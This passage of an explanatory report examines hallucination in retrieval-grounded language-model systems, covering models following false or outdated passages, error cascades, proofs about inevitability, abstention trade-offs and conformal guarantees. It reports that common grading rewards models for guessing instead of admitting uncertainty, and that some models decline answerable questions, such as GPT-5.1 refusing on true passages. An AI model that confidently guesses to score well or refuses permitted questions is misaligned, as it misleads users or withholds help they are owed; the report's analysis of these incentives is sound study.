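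The models had almost no knowledge of newer events to check the passage against. Without a passage, they answered only 1.3% to 10.0% of those questions correctly, and most of them repeated the false answer about nine times in ten when the passage contained it. A model has the same problem with a company's internal rules. It has no independent knowledge of when this company introduced a collection fee, so nothing in its training contradicts the 2023 guide.

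Every model tested on the older events did worse with Verify, even though that prompt tells the model to check the passage. GPT-5.1 also got fewer answers right when the passage was true (62.5% instead of 92.3%), mostly because it declined to answer. Lai and Huang traced the harm to the other half of the prompt, which gives the passage priority. On 902 of the newer questions, giving the passage priority without asking for a check increased false answers, and adding the check then reduced them. Another prompt, which warned the model about misleading passages and gave priority to its own knowledge, restored between 82.5% and 98.9% of the correct answers that Verify had displaced on the older events. Accuracy on true passages changed by less than one point.

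That prompt would suit a general search assistant better than the heater company, which wants its assistant to follow the current terms even if they differ from what is usual elsewhere. The company would do better to remove the old guide from the index. Lai and Huang showed each model a single fluent passage that a language model had written to support a false answer. A real search usually returns several passages, and a second one may give the correct answer. When Wu and colleagues added four more documents to each question, GPT-4o and Claude Opus followed the wrong document less often, but their overall accuracy also fell.

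### When the model falls back on memory

Other experiments show the opposite problem, in which the passage is right and the model ignores it. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) reports that the accuracy of Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open-weight model, fell from 71% to 56% when the passages contradicted what it had learned. Answers counted as accurate only if they followed the passage, so the model lost accuracy when it answered from memory instead.

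Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, suggests why such studies disagree. Longpre and colleagues (2021) found that models kept their trained answer about 47% of the time, while Xie and colleagues (2024) found that models followed the passage about 96% of the time. Longpre and colleagues swapped one name for another and left the rest of the passage alone, which can leave clues that something is wrong. Xie and colleagues used newly written passages that were coherent throughout.

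The *Faithfulness-QA* training set (Ju, Wang and Zhang, 2026) shows how obvious the clues can be. Software replaced Chicago with another city, so a passage about the actor David Soul gives his birthplace as "Amritsar, Illinois". *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* also used swapped names, which may partly explain why Qwen3-8B resisted. Ju and colleagues attribute the general problem to standard training, which rewards a model equally for predicting the next fragment of text from the passage or from memory, so the model never learns which to follow when they conflict.

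Jeripity Venkata's own experiment placed one false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director for a film, before each of 450 questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the false sentence 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. This is the work of one independent researcher, and one-sentence contexts are very different from real search results. Still, together with *FutureBench*, it suggests that recent commercial models are more likely to follow an inaccurate document than to ignore an accurate one.

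Instructions make a large difference but don't give full control. When Jeripity Venkata told five models to use their own knowledge, they still followed the false sentence between 6% and 71% of the time, depending on the model. *Task Matters* (2025) tested the same kind of task, and counted a fact as learned only if the model gave the same answer however the question was worded. According to Jeripity Venkata's summary, GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% on tasks that called for its own knowledge, but 33.7% once the prompt included a plausible passage that contradicted that knowledge.

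### Misreading and merging

A model can give a wrong answer even when it has the right passage. Lai and Huang's newer events are a reasonable test of how well models read a passage, because the models could seldom answer from memory. With a true passage and the ordinary prompt, accuracy ranged from 71.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 86.9% for GPT-5.1. The shortfall includes refusals as well as wrong answers. The automated judge may also have marked some correct answers wrong, although a second judge agreed with its labels on 92.0% of a sample of 200.

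Joren and colleagues looked at cases where the retrieved text contained enough information to answer the question but the model still got it wrong. In some cases, the source disagreed with the answer key. In others, the model had all the facts but failed to combine them, for example when the question required arithmetic. In a substantial number of cases, they couldn't determine the cause.

Models answer less accurately when they are also given irrelevant passages. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* added passages that resembled the question but had no bearing on it, and Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 71% to 59% even though the original passage was still there. Models also overlook relevant information halfway through a long input, which Mishra and colleagues describe as the "lost in the middle" effect. For the heater company, the likely problem is a search that returns the terms for three similar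 heaters. The model could then take the warranty period from one set of terms and the exclusions from another, and the answer would still read perfectly well.

### Copying and recall inside the model

Readers can't tell from a correct answer whether the model took it from the passage or from memory, because the words would be the same either way. Some researchers therefore look at the model's internal calculations. A language model processes text in layers, each of which updates a long list of numbers for each fragment of the text. In these updates, attention heads bring in information from earlier in the text, including the retrieved passages, and feed-forward networks add information that the model stored during training.

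*ReDeEP* (2024) identifies attention heads that copy text from the retrieved passages ("copying heads") and feed-forward networks that contribute facts stored in the model. In hallucinated answers, the copying heads picked up the retrieved information less accurately and the feed-forward networks added more stored information than in cases where the model had the truthful answer stored. *ReDeEP* also includes a method that strengthens the copying heads and weakens the feed-forward networks while the model generates its answer.

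*Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2025) presents RAGLens, a detector that uses finer signals to identify unfaithful answers. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites the model's internal numbers as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at any one point. Many features correspond to something a person can recognise. RAGLens records the highest value each feature reaches in an answer, keeps the features that best separate faithful answers from unfaithful ones, and combines them into a score.

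Xiong and colleagues compared the two methods by AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random unfaithful answer higher than a random faithful one. Guessing would give 0.5. On two collections of answers from two Llama 2 models, RAGLens reached 0.84 to 0.90 and *ReDeEP* 0.75 to 0.84. Something inside these models therefore differs when they depart from their sources, but not reliably enough to identify every case. Llama 2 is also an old model, and features found in one model don't carry over to another.

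Copying and recall may be less distinct than these results imply. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes work by Li and colleagues (2025) in which attention heads that had favoured the context switched to favouring memory, or the reverse, when the degree of conflict between the two changed slightly. Adjusting a single head may therefore not reliably make a model draw more on its sources.

Models mix copying with recall, which also helps explain content errors, where the cited source is real but doesn't contain the claim. When the retrieved text is insufficient, a model may still answer correctly, as happened on more than a third of such questions in the public sets. At least part of that answer came from memory or a guess. If the system requires a citation for every sentence, the model can only cite a passage that doesn't fully support what it wrote, as with the tank size in the heater answer.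 Requiring more citations may therefore not make the answer better supported.

### How one error leads to another

Once a model has written a false sentence, that sentence becomes part of the text from which it writes the next one. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) traced how much each part of an answer depended on the supplied context and how much on the model's own earlier text. The hallucinated parts depended more on the earlier text. Hu and colleagues suggest that the model treats a statement of fact like a connecting phrase, such as "as a result", which only has to fit the preceding words.

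In a conversation, earlier answers stay in the prompt along with the new question. Fan and colleagues counted how many of the incorrect references in the first turn of HalluHard's research conversations came back in later turns:

| Model, without web search | Incorrect references in the first turn | Repeated later | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 166 | 34 | 20.5% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 152 | 19 | 12.5% |
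| Claude Opus 4.5 | 256 | 10 | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 433 | 16 | 3.7% |

The other three models in the count fell between 5% and 10%. None of them could search, so the figures show that errors carry over in a conversation but don't measure how often this happens in a grounded one. The count also includes only exact repeats, so it misses answers that build on a false claim without citing the same reference again.

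Hallucination rates rose in later turns of the conversations about law, research and medicine. Fan and colleagues attribute the rise to models building on their own mistakes, but the follow-up questions may have asked for more obscure details. The rate fell in the programming conversations, and they do attribute this fall to the questions, which narrowed from building a whole program to fixing one function.

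A model's earlier answer can also weaken the effect of a later source. In a second version of the experiment with false sentences, Jeripity Venkata first let each model answer from memory, then showed it the contradicting sentence and asked again. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the sentence 85.1% of the time instead of 99.1%, and GPT-5.5 84.0% instead of 98.4%. All five models followed it less often when the subject was well known. Llama 4 Maverick did so on 84.6% of the questions about the most obscure subjects and 53.8% of those about the most popular. Resistance was useful here because the sentence was false, but the same tendency would protect a mistaken first answer from correction.

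Systems that search repeatedly can run into this problem within a single answer. In the loop Mishra and colleagues describe, working memory holds the model's intermediate conclusions as well as the retrieved passages, so a wrong conclusion can shape the next query. Suppose the heater assistant wrongly concludes from its first search that the customer owns the 2023 model. It then searches for the 2023 terms and quotes them accurately, so every citation in the final answer passes inspection even though the answer is about the wrong heater.

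If an answer depends on five steps and each is right 98% of the time, independently of the others, at least one step will be wrong in 9.6% of cases. But later searches may expose an earlier mistake. If the system noticed and repaired half of the wrong steps, the figure would fall to 4.9%. Repeated search can also find documents that a single search misses. Whether repeated search reduces errors overall depends on how often the model revises a conclusion when new evidence contradicts it, and Jeripity Venkata's result gives some cause for concern about that.

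### Dividing the error rate in two

We can get a rough idea of what each improvement is worth by splitting the error rate according to whether the system had sufficient context. In this calculation, sufficient means enough to answer *correctly*, so an outdated document doesn't count. Let *c* be the share of questions with sufficient context and *u* the share of answers to them that are wrong. For the remaining questions, let *a* be the share that the system answers anyway and *w* the share of those answers that are wrong. Then

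error rate = *c* × *u* + (1 − *c*) × *a* × *w*.

Suppose the organisation's system has sufficient context 95% of the time, and 1% of its answers in those cases are unfaithful to the text and wrong. Those errors make up 95% × 1%, or 0.95%, of all responses. In the other 5% of cases, the system answers half the time and refuses otherwise, and 42% of its answers are wrong. That adds 5% × 50% × 42%, or 1.05%. The total is 2%, or 200 wrong answers among the month's 10,000 responses, which include refusals. These numbers are invented, although 42% is close to the 40% for GPT-4o in Joren and colleagues' hand-labelled examples.

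| Change to the system | Wrong answers per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 200 |
| The search fails half as often | 150 |
| The model reads sufficient text perfectly | 105 |
| The search always finds sufficient text | 100 |
| The model always declines when the text is insufficient | 95 |

Perfect reading would remove 95 of the 200 errors, perfect search would remove 100, and perfect abstention would remove 105. But the system currently answers 250 questions a month without sufficient context and gets 145 of them right, so declining them all would also lose those 145 correct answers. That would be worthwhile for questions about drug doses, but perhaps not for questions about delivery times.

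The balance between the two terms varies a great deal from model to model. In the hand-labelled examples, GPT-4o made 16 errors, eight with sufficient text and eight without. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made 21, of which only two came with sufficient text, so perfect reading would hardly have helped it. (Those examples use the looser definition, under which a wrong source can be sufficient.)

The second term also combines cases where the search finds nothing useful, which gives the model some reason to decline to answer, with cases where it finds an outdated rule, which gives the model no such reason. If outdated documents affected just 1% of all questions and the model followed them nine times in ten, as most models did with false passages about newer events, they would account for 90 of the 105 errors in the second term. The organisation could then prevent more errors by deleting old files than by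 buying a better model.

The organisation cannot always improve one term without affecting the other. Retrieving more passages makes it more likely that the answer is among them, but also gives the model more irrelevant text to misread. Suppose extra passages raised the share of questions with sufficient context from 95% to 97%, but also raised the error rate on those questions from 1% to 1.5%. Wrong answers would then rise slightly, from 200 a month to about 209.

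## Can the error rate be brought to zero?

In theory, two of the improvements above could together bring the error rate to zero. If the model made no errors when the retrieved text was sufficient and always declined to answer when it wasn't, both terms of the formula would be zero. However, several papers, including *Hallucination is Inevitable*, offer proofs that language models must hallucinate. Each proof depends on assumptions that grounded systems don't always meet.

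### Facts that appear only once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) discusses statements such as one that a woman ate a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. A model has no rule for working out whether such a statement is true, so it can only know if somebody wrote it down. The argument doesn't cover sums, because a model can learn the rules of arithmetic.

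The proof concerns calibrated models. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she gives a 30% chance of rain. Kalai and Vempala call a language model calibrated if the statements it produces with a given probability appear about that often in real text. Pretraining, the first stage of training, pushes models towards calibration because it rewards them for predicting text well.

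Suppose 20% of the statements in the training text appear there exactly once. By a statistical estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, the chance that the next statement from the same source will be new is then also about 20%. A calibrated model has to reserve about that much probability for facts it has never seen. But it can't tell which unseen statements are true, and there are far more false lunches than true ones, so nearly all of the 20% goes to falsehoods. The simplest version of the result is

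hallucination rate ≥ *m* − miscalibration − 300 × *F*/*H* − 7/√*n*,

where *m* is the share of facts that appear exactly once, *F* is the number of facts, *H* is the number of possible false statements of the same kind, and *n* is the number of training documents. With a million documents, perfect calibration, a negligible *F*/*H* and *m* at 20%, the model would hallucinate at least 19.3% of the time. The bound holds with a probability of at least 99%.

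Kalai and Vempala assume that the training text contains no errors, that each document states at most one fact, and that the model writes without a prompt. They also assume that the unseen statements are, on average, equally likely to be true. *Innovation* (2026) explains that their framework has no independent notion of truth, so a model trained on Wikipedia counts as hallucinating whenever it produces a statement that Wikipedia doesn't contain.

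Kalai and Vempala warn against concluding that hallucination is inevitable, since later training can reduce it, though it makes models less well calibrated. They also find no statistical reason for models to invent publications. Most publications appear many times, in reference lists and on their authors' web pages, so few of them are one-off facts. Models still invent them, perhaps because they have limited room to store titles.

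### Recognising a valid statement

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the argument to other kinds of error by comparing writing with an easier task. Someone mixes valid statements with an equal number of random errors, and a classifier has to tell them apart. Any language model can serve as the classifier if we count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/*E*, where *E* is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

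error rate ≥ 2 × *q* − *V*/*E* − *δ*,

where *q* is the share of statements the classifier gets wrong, *V* is the number of valid statements, and *δ* measures miscalibration.

Suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date, including the right one. It therefore misclassifies all the valid statements, which make up half the test, so *q* is 0.5. With *V*/*E* at 1/364 and *δ* at zero, the bound is 99.7%. A model that picked a date at random would be wrong 364 times in 365, which is also 99.7%.

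This version of the proof allows for prompts, and for training text that includes "I don't know". But it gives a meaningful lower bound on the error rate only if *δ* is small, as it should be for a base model (one that has only been pretrained). In a passage headed "Hallucinations are inevitable only for base models", Kalai and colleagues describe a system that never hallucinates. It has a calculator and a database of answers to a fixed set of questions, and it replies "I don't know" to everything else. The bound doesn't rule this system out, because the system is badly calibrated.

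### Truth defined to contradict the model

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, use a different argument, which doesn't depend on calibration or training data. They define truth as a function *f* that gives the only correct output for every possible input, and they count any departure from *f* as a hallucination. They then list all the models in a set, at every stage of training, alongside all possible questions. A small invented example shows the method:

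| | Question 0 | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | **yes** | no | yes |
| Model 1 | no | **no** | yes |
| Model 2 | yes | yes | **yes** |
| Truth | no | yes | no |

The last row reverses the answers on the diagonal, so every model gets at least one question wrong. In symbols, *f*(*s*ᵢ) = Δ(*h*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ)), where *f*(*s*ᵢ) is the correct answer to question *s*ᵢ, *h*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ) is the answer from model *h*ᵢ, and Δ is any rule whose output differs from its input. A variant of the construction makes every model wrong on infinitely many questions.

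The proof is valid, but an organisation can learn very little from it about its own error rate. Xu and colleagues show that every model gives wrong answers under some truth function, but that function need not match the facts about water heaters. Under their definition, "I don't know" also counts as a hallucination whenever *f* gives another answer. A system can also be wrong on infinitely many questions and still have a tiny error rate. For example, it could fail on every question longer than a million words without any user noticing. Suzuki, He and colleagues make a similar objection in the title of their reply, *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025).

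*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes from the theorem that models need retrieval and human intervention because they can't eliminate hallucination by themselves. That may be good advice, but the theorem doesn't support the part about retrieval. A model combined with a fixed set of documents is still a computer program, so the theorem applies to it too. Retrieval helps because the documents answer questions that people actually ask.

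### What the proofs imply for grounded systems

A model can't reliably recall a fact that appears in one internal document, such as a collection fee, but once the search has found the document, the model only has to read it. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical argument that a model must make errors against a supplied source, because a system that can check its statements against the source can filter out the ones that fail. The bound from the 2025 paper also covers prompts that contain retrieved text, but if the model can easily tell which statements the text supports, *q* is close to zero and so is the bound.

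These proofs mainly concern what a model adds from memory. They don't show how much errors could fall if the model read its sources better. The filter would have to be reliable, and even then it would pass an accurate quotation from the outdated 2023 guide.

Kalai and colleagues also caution that search does not prevent every error. When search fails to produce a confident answer, the usual way of grading models still rewards guessing. Search may also fail to prevent miscalculations. For example, the assistant could find the 24-month warranty term and then miscount the months since the purchase.

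### Making wrong answers cost something

Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is only 10% sure still gains a tenth of a point on average by guessing. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten widely used tests they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, while the tenth gave partial credit. Developers choose between versions of a model partly by such scores, so they may end up favouring the version that guesses.

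The proposed remedy is to put a confidence threshold *t* in the question itself. The model should answer only if it is more than *t* confident, because a correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model with a probability *p* of being right can then expect to score

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. At *t* = 0.9 a wrong answer costs nine points. A model that is 80% sure would lose one point on average by answering, and a model that is 95% sure would gain half a point. (At *t* = 0.75 the penalty is three points, although the 2025 paper misprints it as two.)

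An organisation can work out its own threshold from its costs. If a wrong answer about a warranty costs €90, and a correct one saves €10 compared with passing the question to a colleague, the assistant should answer only when it is more than 90% sure.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested how ordinary grading scores a simple method of reducing errors. Each model answered 4,326 SimpleQA questions twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and declined to answer if they didn't. The table gives percentages of all questions. The paper reports the correct answers and a score that subtracts wrong answers from correct ones, and the other figures follow from those two.

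| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Correct, with check | Wrong, with check | Declined, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 1 | 61 | 9 | 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 7 | 42 | 14 | 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 4 | 36 | 15 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 33 | 34 | 20 | 46 |

The check cut GPT-5's wrong answers by about two thirds, yet every model got fewer questions right, so a leaderboard that counts only correct answers would rank the safer version lower. When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the version with the check scored higher for all four models at every penalty tested, including zero. (With no penalty, the model chose the better of its two answers instead of declining.)

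An organisation can't assume that an assistant told to answer only when it is 90% sure will do so. With penalties of three and nine points, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by declining every question. They were much less reliable than the stated threshold required.

### How much each avoided error costs

Instructions can still change a model's behaviour a great deal. Under ordinary conditions, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% of the SimpleQA questions right and 20.8% wrong, and declined the other 63.2%. When the prompt stated that wrong answers carried no penalty, it got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong, and declined only 1.5%. More than nine in ten of the extra answers were wrong, so the model had missed few correct answers by declining those questions.

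As the remaining answers get better, the system must withhold more correct answers for each error it avoids by declining. Suppose the organisation's system could accurately estimate its confidence, and its 10,000 monthly answers fell into three groups: 8,000 with a 99.5% chance of being right, 1,500 with a 96% chance, and 500 with an 80% chance. Together they would contain the same 200 errors.

| Rule | Questions answered | Wrong answers | Error rate among answers | Correct answers lost per error avoided, compared with the row above |
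|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 10,000 | 200 | 2.0% | |
| Answer above 90% confidence | 9,500 | 100 | 1.1% | 4 |
| Answer above 98% confidence | 8,000 | 40 | 0.5% | 24 |
| Answer only when certain | 0 | 0 | none | 199 |

The organisation could halve its errors by declining to answer one question in twenty. Removing the last 40 errors would mean giving up 7,960 correct answers. The last column shows the scoring rule's penalties, *t*/(1 − *t*), at 80%, 96% and 99.5%. A higher threshold is therefore worthwhile only if one wrong answer does more harm than losing the number of correct answers shown in that column.

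### How much models differ in declining

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, measures this trade-off using 6,000 questions on 42 topics, which models answer from memory. Because the test involves no retrieval, its results don't measure the error rate of a grounded system. They are more useful as evidence of what a model does when it doesn't know the answer, which also matters when a search finds nothing.

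The test's main score, the Omniscience Index, rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and ignores refusals. It runs from −100 to 100, and a model that declines every question gets zero. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, only four of the first 40 models scored above zero, so the other 36 would have done at least as well by declining every question.

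Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, which is easy to misread. It is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model didn't get right, so it measures how often the model gives a wrong answer when it could have declined. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis listed a version of Grok 4.20 with the lowest rate, at 17%, while GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, at 57%. By June, Artificial Analysis reported that a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, at 1%, and the next lowest was 12%. A model that small can't have stored many obscure facts, so it almost certainly gets its 1% by declining nearly everything it doesn't know.

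Two hypothetical models show why a buyer needs more than one of these numbers. Out of 100 questions, the first gets 55 right and 40 wrong, and the second gets 20 right and 5 wrong. Both score 15 on the index. But the first has a hallucination rate of 89% (40 of the 45 questions it didn't answer correctly), while the second has a rate of 6% (5 of 80). If another source can supply the answers, the second model may be the better choice for a grounded system, provided it also reads that source well, which this test doesn't measure.

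### Quotations and catalogues

Developers can also rule out certain errors by limiting what a system can write. A quote-only system returns only word-for-word passages. Software can compare each quotation with the document character by character and catch any invented wording before it reaches the reader. Kalai and colleagues make the same point with an extreme case, a model that would never err because it only repeated text from error-free training data.

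A quote-only assistant would still repeat errors in the company's documents, such as the 2023 promise of free collection. It could also quote the registration rule for an extended warranty without the heading that shows which warranty the rule applies to. And the support employee would have to combine the passages into an answer, which is the work the company bought the assistant to do.

With a catalogue check, the model writes freely and software compares every citation with a list of documents that exist. The heater company has a complete list of its service bulletins, so software could have found that Bulletin 48 does not exist and blocked the citation. In a stricter design, the model chooses from the numbered documents that the search returned, and software fills in the title and date. Kalai and colleagues note in their 2026 paper that a neural network is less reliable than a database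 of publication titles, even if the database is built from the same training data.

Checking references against a complete and accurate catalogue can eliminate invented ones, because a title is either on the list or it isn't. But no list can be used to determine whether a document supports a sentence, because that depends on what both texts mean, and people can phrase claims in endless ways. Most of the failed claims in answers to Fan and colleagues' research questions with search on cited real sources, so even a perfect catalogue would not have caught them.

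The stricter design could increase content errors, because any rule that forces a model to cite something can do so. A model with no source for its claim about repair times may cite the warranty terms instead of inventing a bulletin, and a lookup would no longer catch the error because the warranty terms exist. The system therefore also needs to be able to leave a claim uncited or drop it.

### Statistical guarantees

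Conformal methods come closer to a promise about content. They aim to guarantee that

P(every claim in the output is factual) ≥ 1 − *α*,

where the developer chooses *α*, the tolerated share of outputs with a false claim. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) credits Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) with introducing a version that scores each claim and deletes those below a cutoff.

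To set the cutoff, people label the claims in a sample of, say, 99 answers. The developer finds, for each answer, the lowest cutoff that would delete all its false claims, then sorts the 99 cutoffs from lowest to highest and uses the 90th. If the next answer resembles the sample, the cutoff it needs is equally likely to fall in any of 100 positions among those 99. The chosen cutoff is high enough in 90 of these positions, so *α* is 10%.

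For the organisation, a 90% guarantee would allow up to 1,000 answers a month with a false claim, far more than the 200 materially wrong answers it gets now. A 99.9% guarantee would need at least 999 labelled answers. No finite sample can give a 100% guarantee unless the system deletes every claim, because an empty answer technically satisfies the formula. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* therefore also measures how often any claims remain after filtering.

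The guarantee also depends on exchangeability, which roughly means that new cases must be drawn in the same way as the labelled ones. If the company launches a new heater, customers will ask different questions, and the old cutoff may no longer work. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* reports that conformal filtering is fragile when the data change or when the system receives distracting passages.

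Retrieval can also break the exchangeability assumption. *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction* (Geissler, Carella and colleagues, 2026) used a conformal method earlier in the process, to keep only passages that probably came from the correct source. This improved answer quality by up to 6% on some datasets, but the paper reports that the guarantee doesn't hold in general, because exchangeability depends on how the retriever is set up.

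| Design | What it can rule out | What can still go wrong | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quote-only | Invented wording | Outdated, irrelevant or misleading quotations | Readers must put the answer together |
| Catalogue check | References to sources that don't exist | Real sources that don't support the claim | Upkeep of a complete list |
| Confidence threshold | Nothing completely | Errors the system is confident about | Correct answers withheld |
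| Conformal filter | Nothing completely, but limits how often false claims remain | Errors within the tolerated share, and more if conditions change | Labelled examples and deleted claims |

### "Inevitable" and "hallucination-free"

A company could combine these designs and, in a narrow enough setting, bring the error rate to zero. An assistant that returned approved answers to 200 fixed questions and passed everything else to a person would not hallucinate, as long as somebody kept the answers correct and the software answered only questions that exactly matched the list. Calling hallucination "inevitable" therefore goes beyond what the proofs establish. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* similarly rejects the word on the grounds that models can abstain, but adds that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no available answer.

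"Hallucination-free" is not an accurate description of these products, since the legal tools that Magesh and colleagues tested hallucinated on at least one query in six. People buy grounded systems to answer questions nobody has prepared for, from documents that keep changing. None of these designs has been shown to eliminate errors under those conditions while still giving useful answers.

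## What does a small error rate add up to over many answers?

An organisation that can't bring its error rate to zero needs to know how many errors to expect. It also needs to know how likely one employee is to receive a wrong answer, and that takes a different calculation.

### Expected errors and the chance of at least one

If a share *p* of answers is wrong and the system gives *n* answers, then on average

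expected errors = *n* × *p*.

If 2% of answers are materially wrong, the organisation's 10,000 monthly answers will contain an average of 200 material errors. The average is the same even if the errors share a cause, because it is the sum of each answer's chance of being wrong.

The chance of at least one error is easiest to find from the chance of none. Each answer is right with probability 1 − *p*. If the errors are independent, so that one wrong answer makes no other answer more or less likely to be wrong, the chance that all *n* answers are right is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. So

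P(at least one error) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Answers | 5% wrong: expected errors | 5%: chance of at least one | 1% wrong: expected errors | 1%: chance of at least one | 0.1% wrong: expected errors | 0.1%: chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 40.1% | 0.1 | 9.6% | 0.01 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 5 | 99.4% | 1 | 63.4% | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 50 | over 99.9% | 10 | over 99.9% | 1 | 63.2% |
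| 10,000 | 500 | over 99.9% | 100 | over 99.9% | 10 | over 99.9% |

When a batch of answers has one expected error, the chance that it contains at least one is about 63%, because some batches contain two or three errors and others contain none. The table also shows that a very good system can look perfect to one person and still produce errors every month for a large organisation. At an error rate of 0.1%, somebody who asks ten questions has about a 1% chance of getting a wrong answer, while an organisation that asks 10,000 should expect ten wrong answers.

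At the organisation's error rate of 2%, a user's chance of having received at least one materially wrong answer first exceeds 50% at the 35th answer. If 200 employees shared the 10,000 monthly answers equally, each would get 50. On average, 127 of them would receive at least one materially wrong answer in a given month and 73 would receive none. Any of the 73 could truthfully tell a manager that the assistant had made no mistakes in their answers, and many of the 127 could sincerely say the same if they hadn't noticed the errors.

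The monthly total will also vary by chance. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation is √(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), or 14, so about 95% of months would have between 173 and 227 errors. A rise from 195 one month to 215 the next is therefore not evidence that the system has got worse.

### From wrong claims to wrong answers

Many published error rates are per claim, but people usually act on whole answers. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports both rates for prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, with web browsing enabled. A language model with web access graded the answers. The per-claim rate includes minor and major errors, while the per-answer rate includes only answers with at least one major error. The last column of the table is calculated from OpenAI's figures.

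| Model | Claims that were wrong | Correct claims per answer | Answers with a major error | Answers with any wrong claim, if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking | 4.5% | 7.2 | 4.8% | 29% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 7.7 | 22.0% | 70% |
| GPT-5-main | 9.6% | 5.9 | 11.6% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 6.8 | 20.6% | 66% |

GPT-5-thinking's answers average 7.2 correct claims, which make up 95.5% of the total, so the average answer has about 7.5 claims. If each claim had an independent 4.5% chance of being wrong, about 29% of answers (1 − 0.955^7.5) would contain at least one wrong claim. OpenAI found a major error in only 4.8% of answers.

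Wrong claims clustering in the same few answers could explain the gap, but the clustering would have to be extreme to explain all of it. A hundred answers contain about 34 wrong claims. If all of them were major and fell in 4.8 answers, each of those answers would have about seven wrong claims, nearly as many as the total number of claims in an average answer.

The gap could also exist because the 4.8% counts only major errors. If errors didn't cluster, a major error in about 0.65% of claims, or one in seven of the wrong claims, would be enough to give 4.8% of answers a major error. This explanation seems easier to believe, although the earlier evidence that one false sentence leads to another suggests that clustering plays some part. OpenAI doesn't give the share of answers with any error in this test, which could be anywhere from 4.8% to 34%.

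At GPT-5-thinking's rates, 10,000 answers would contain about 3,400 wrong claims, and 480 of the answers would have a major error. Major errors aren't necessarily material, and some of the answers used to measure these rates may not have been grounded, since a model with browsing enabled can answer without searching.

The grader also adds uncertainty. People who independently assessed the same claims agreed with it 75% of the time. OpenAI looked at the disagreements and concluded that the grader tends to find more genuine errors than people do. Even so, 75% agreement is a weak basis for an exact rate of 4.5%. The comparison between models is more reliable, as long as the grader makes similar mistakes on all of them.

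### Newer models

OpenAI repeated the test for GPT-5.2 in December 2025. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes GPT-5.2 Thinking as on par with its predecessors or slightly better. With browsing, under 1% of its output was hallucinated in each of five fields, including law, finance and current events. The card shows the overall rates only in charts, but an article by Lyubimova lists them:

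| Model | Claims that were wrong | Answers with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

These rates can't be added to the table from the earlier card. GPT-5 Thinking appears in both cards, but its rate for claims is now a quarter of what it was, while its rate for answers is 50% higher. OpenAI uses the latest version of each older model, but an update to the model is unlikely to move the two rates in opposite directions. A change in the prompts, the grader or the method of dividing answers into claims is a more likely cause.

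The two rates in the newer table are compatible. If 5.8 of every 100 answers from GPT-5.2 have a major error, those 100 answers contain at least 5.8 wrong claims. If 0.8% of claims are wrong, the 100 answers must contain at least 725 claims, or just over seven each. A claim error rate below 1% therefore doesn't imply that fewer than 1% of answers contain an error.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* (2025) gives a simpler measure, the share of ChatGPT answers without errors. Search raised that share from 88.0% to 93.9% for GPT-5.2 Thinking and from 87.3% to 91.2% for GPT-5.1 Thinking. If 6.1% of answers contained an error, as with GPT-5.2 Thinking using search, the organisation would receive 610 such answers each month. If a third of those errors were material, it would again receive roughly 200 answers with a material error. OpenAI ran this test at the highest reasoning setting, which many users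 won't choose, and warns that the models it used to detect errors can be wrong.

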